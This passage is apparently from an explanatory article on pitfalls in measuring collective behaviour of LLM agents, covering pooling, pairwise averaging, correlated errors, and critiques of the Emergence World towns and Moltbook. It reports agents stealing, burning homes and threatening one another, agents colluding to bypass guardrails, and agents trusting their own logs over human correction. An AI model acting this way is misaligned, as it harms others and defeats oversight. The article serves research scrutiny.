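|---|---|---|
| Synergy in the guessing game | Detection, though different versions of the test disagree | No forecasts for new groups |
| Collusion probes | Localisation, and some causal evidence from erasing the probe's direction | Uninstructed collusion, and thresholds on new tasks |
| Replacing an agent's message | Causal identification of its immediate effect | Effects on the whole group, unless the run continues |
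| Notes about price wars | Causal identification | Forecasts for other markets |
| Response tables for the naming game | Prediction at several group sizes | Free conversation and long memories |
| Effective information, dynamical independence and collective agency | None | Any test on such groups |

The evidence on price wars comes from Fish and colleagues, who returned a simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding price wars from another run, and let the agent continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between notes and prices, because only the notes had changed.

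Riedl and Rosas place the guessing game higher than it appears in the table because they count the random assignment of prompts as causal identification and the theory-of-mind prompt as a means of control. Random assignment can show that a prompt changes the synergy score, but not that synergy makes a group more successful. For prediction, they list only a conjecture that text that requires thinking about other people's beliefs will increase synergy among certain components inside a single model. Even if it is correct, it won't predict what a group does.

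Riedl and Rosas describe a study of attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between the words of a text. Removing heads with high synergy harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing heads with high redundancy. A tester could try the same with agents by removing the pair with the highest synergy in some runs and a random pair in others. If synergy matters for the task, removing the high-synergy pair should harm performance more.

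## Mistakes in reading statistics about a whole group

A measure can pass these tests and still mislead, because people often make mistakes when they combine or explain its values. A reader can detect most of the mistakes below if the report gives the right details.

### Pooling groups that differ

Suppose 100 groups play a guessing game, each with its own target. Every agent guesses the right share for its group plus a random error, and no agent reacts to any other. The right shares vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5, and so do the agents' errors within a group. If an analyst pools the guesses from all the groups, two agents in the same group will appear correlated at

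variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups) = 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5.

Within any one group, the agents' guesses have zero correlation from round to round. The correlation of 0.5 arises only because the groups had different targets.

Pooling data across groups can also hide real coordination. If one of the two agents in each group goes up by exactly as much as the other goes down, their correlation within the group is −1. But if the variance between groups and the variance within groups are both 25, their correlation in the pooled data is (25 − 25) / 50 = 0.

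A single correlation calculated from thousands of rounds, with no values for separate groups, is a warning sign. Calculating the correlation across rounds within each group and then averaging over groups fixes the problem. Subtracting the group's average guess in each round from every agent's guess is a poor shortcut, because in a group of ten the differences must add up to zero, so unrelated agents would appear correlated at −1/9.

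### Averaging over all pairs

Two coordinating agents in a group of ten form only one of its 45 pairs. If that pair has a synergy score of 1 bit and the other 44 pairs score zero, the median is zero and the mean is 0.02 bits. The median stays at zero until eight agents all coordinate with one another, because seven agents form only 21 of the 45 pairs. Riedl's score for each group in the guessing game was a median over pairs, so a low score doesn't rule out a coordinating pair.

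The tester could find the pair from the highest score, but the highest of 45 scores is often large by luck. If each pair has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck and the pairs are independent, at least one will pass in about 90 per cent of groups. The tester should therefore compare the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffled version of the data. A report that gives a median or mean should also show the individual scores.

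### Counting copies as independent agents

When 97 of 100 agents approve a plan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if their errors are positively correlated. The earlier formula for agents in the same run, n / [1 + (n − 1)r], also gives the effective number of independent agents here, where r is the correlation between the agents' errors. This number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.3, 100 agents count as 3.26 independent ones, and 1,000 agents count as only 3.33.

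A tester can estimate r from questions with known answers. If each agent is wrong with probability p, and two agents are both wrong with probability p₂, then

r = (p₂ − p²) / [p(1 − p)].

For example, if each agent is wrong on 20 per cent of questions and a pair is wrong together on 8.8 per cent, r is (0.088 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.3. The formula for the effective number applies to averages. It doesn't give the chance that all the agents fail at once, which also depends on how failures cluster among three or more agents.

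Agents make this mistake too. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where 27 agents from several developers work on shared goals. Some of them hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents trusted their logs instead. But the logs showed only that the agents had searched, and having many of them added no evidence because they all stemmed from the same hallucination.

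### Mistaking similarity for interaction

Copies of one model can agree without any contact. If each copy independently picks option A 90 per cent of the time, two copies make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, and ten copies all pick A in 35 per cent of runs. It would therefore be wrong to attribute an 85 per cent agreement rate in groups entirely to discussion, because most of that agreement would occur without it.

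The tester can measure the baseline without new runs by comparing each agent with agents from other runs of the same task. In this example, only the 3 percentage points above the baseline need another explanation. These may also come from something the agents in a run share, such as a document, so the tester still has to change one agent's message and see whether the others respond.

### Pass-or-fail scores that create a jump

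If a different agent does each step of a ten-step job, and the group passes only if every step is right, steady improvement in the agents looks like a sudden improvement in the group.

| Chance that each agent gets its step right | Chance that the group passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Researchers have disputed this effect in single models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be missing from smaller language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, performance rose smoothly. A 2024 study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues then found that on some tasks, even with a continuous score, models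 stayed at chance until their training error fell below a certain level. So scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

Groups can also show real jumps in behaviour, as when a small majority in the naming game grows into a consensus. A report should therefore give both the pass rate, which matters to someone who needs all ten steps to work, and the underlying score. It should also include results from several points on either side of the jump.

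### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

A tester who tries four group signals, three bin sizes and five time lags has run 60 versions of the same test. If each version has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 95 per cent. The versions usually overlap, which lowers that figure, but readers can't correct for the search if the report mentions only the best version. An unexplained, unusual choice, such as a lag of exactly three rounds, is a warning sign.

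The safest remedy is to fix the choices before the main runs. Otherwise, the tester can repeat the whole search on every shuffled dataset and compare the best real result with the best result from each shuffled dataset. Dividing the significance threshold by 60 also works, but the threshold then falls to about 0.0008, and a null test needs about 1,200 shuffles to reach it.

### Optimising for the measure

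A measure that predicts success can stop predicting it once developers optimize for it. Suppose a diversity score is the sum of two independent parts, useful differences in approach and differences in wording, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer tries 100 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that will come from useful differences. Training agents on the score could be worse, because new wording is easier to produce than a new approach.

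Kozobarich gives a similar example from TerraLingua, the simulated society whose agents leave artefacts for later agents. When researchers encouraged the agents to create novel artefacts, they produced more for a while, but the society became less stable because they put less effort into gathering resources.

Readers should be suspicious when a report shows a group score improving with every version but leaves out the outcome the score was supposed to predict. Developers can avoid using the score in training or to select prompts, and can check after every major change whether it still predicts the outcome.

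### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Several of these errors matter for the most publicised group experiment of 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents could vote on laws, trade credits, steal, punch one another and burn buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy.

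| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The crime figures come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company that ran the study. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237 crimes. An automatic classifier flagged 600 violations there, but it also counted attempts and mentions of crimes.

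The researchers argue that short tests resemble exams and miss what develops over weeks. They gave all five towns the same roles, rules and tools, so the prompts alone can't explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents committed none. They published their prompts and logs. When they checked the deception flags against records of credits and votes, they could confirm only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town.

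The main weakness is the number of runs. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and found the same broad pattern, but they don't say how many times and show results from only one run of each. They say the study can't support a ranking of models, but that caution is easily lost in news coverage. Fortune (2026) described the towns as governed by Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, although the researchers had chosen cheaper versions of these companies' models.

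#### Did agents learn crime from their neighbours?

Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from others, because Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. This claim is based on three acts by one Claude agent, Kade, out of 4,122 actions. After another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent in the town committed no crimes.

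Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude-only town, so the comparison can't show whether Kade's norms had changed or whether a Claude agent would have retaliated on the first day. Adding a scripted arsonist to a Claude-only town would help separate these explanations.

The mixed town seemed to have the opposite effect on Grok agents, whose violation rate was 0.4 per cent there and 4.6 per cent in the Grok-only town. But Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, compared with all ten in the Grok-only town. A fair test would compare the same roles or rotate the models through them.

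Deepak Akkil also told the magazine Shaastra that behaviour cascades, that an agent that receives a hug "tends to hug other agents in the next hour", and that crimes spread in the same way. Shared circumstances could also produce this pattern. Suppose festivals fill a tenth of the hours, and each agent has a 50 per cent chance of hugging someone in a festival hour and a 5 per cent chance in any other hour. Overall, an agent hugs someone in 9.5 per cent of hours. If festivals last much longer than an hour, an agent's chance of hugging someone is about 29 per cent in the hour after another agent hugs someone, even though no agent influences any other.

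#### Tipping points and time

Emergence AI also claims that agent societies hit tipping points instead of declining gradually. It counts a town as collapsed when fewer than half of its agents are still working, and this cutoff can make a change look more sudden than it is. For example, if a town has ten agents and each one's survival is independent of the others', lowering each agent's chance of survival from 60 to 40 per cent raises the chance of collapse from 17 to 63 per cent.

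Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because it had reached saturation or the agents had begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation, given on the company's page, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Crimes per living agent would be a better measure.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to agents having a long time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't fit the Grok town, where five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The paper also suggests that the first week of data could predict what happens to a town, but two of the five towns had already died out by then.

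#### How the prompts shaped behaviour

The instructions gave agents reasons to fight. One role, Anchor, was told to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. Another, Blackbox, was told "Take what you can". All agents read that punching and intimidating others would restore their influence, though the same passage called violence criminal. The crime counts therefore measure how models play these roles, not how often agents would turn to crime without such prompting. The results are still meaningful, because models responded to these instructions very differently.

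Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town from the published material and ran it 95 times, including pilots. They used a newer Grok model and runs of only two or three simulated days. In three runs with the same rules and no enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how violent a Grok town usually is.

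In the second study, the rewards for crime were raised until a pilot town had at least ten crimes a day, so the overall level of violence is partly a result of the study's design. Anchor committed 90 per cent of the crimes in that study. The table adds up the crimes from five runs of each version.

| Enforcement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
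| Punishment based on witness reports | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment based on signed records | 260 | 9 |

Punishment appears to have increased crime in the totals but reduced it when Anchor is left out. Leaving out an agent after seeing the results can also mislead, so a report should give both columns. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a record-keeping system they had helped to design, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

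*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Emergence AI ran eight simulations and found that agents easily team up to get around safety restrictions. To show that teamwork made the difference, such a study also needs runs in which a single agent faces the same restrictions with as much time and computation as the group.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos*. The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of independent agents. In February 2026, the security firm Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that people could post as agents and that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an agent.

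A striking post on Moltbook could come from an agent acting unprompted, an agent following its owner's orders, or a person. Similar posts from thousands of agents could all come from one owner's prompt. Moltbook is also a single run with no control group, however many agents join.

Moltbook is still worth studying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes agents on Moltbook because they operate in a real community, which a simulated town can't fully reproduce. To find out the community's effect on agents, researchers could add their own agents with known prompts and record everything those agents read. They could then give identical agents the same posts with some removed, and compare what the two sets write.

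### What a report should include

Najarro and colleagues also require that a result hold when incidental details of the set-up change. In a simulated town, these might include the agents' names or the order in which they act. The table lists what a reader needs to detect results that fail this requirement, as well as the errors above.

| What to report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The number of runs and the result of each, including any that stopped early | Whether one unusual run stands for all of them |
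| Results for each group and each agent, as well as totals | Whether pooling created the effect, or one agent caused it |
| Scores for every pair of agents | Whether an average hides a few that coordinate |
| The number of different models, prompts and owners, and the correlation between agents' errors | How many independent agents the evidence is worth |
| Results for agents that had no contact | Whether the agents are merely alike |
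| The underlying score behind each pass mark or label | Whether the scoring created a jump |
| Every group signal, bin size and lag tried, and when the tester chose among them | Whether the result is the best of many attempts |
| Any use of the measure in training or in choosing prompts | Whether it may have stopped tracking the outcome |
| Full prompts, roles, rewards and human interventions | How far people shaped the behaviour |
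| The definition of each counted event, and the error rate of any automatic judge | Whether two counts measure the same thing |
| Results with incidental details changed | Whether the behaviour depends on an accident of the set-up |
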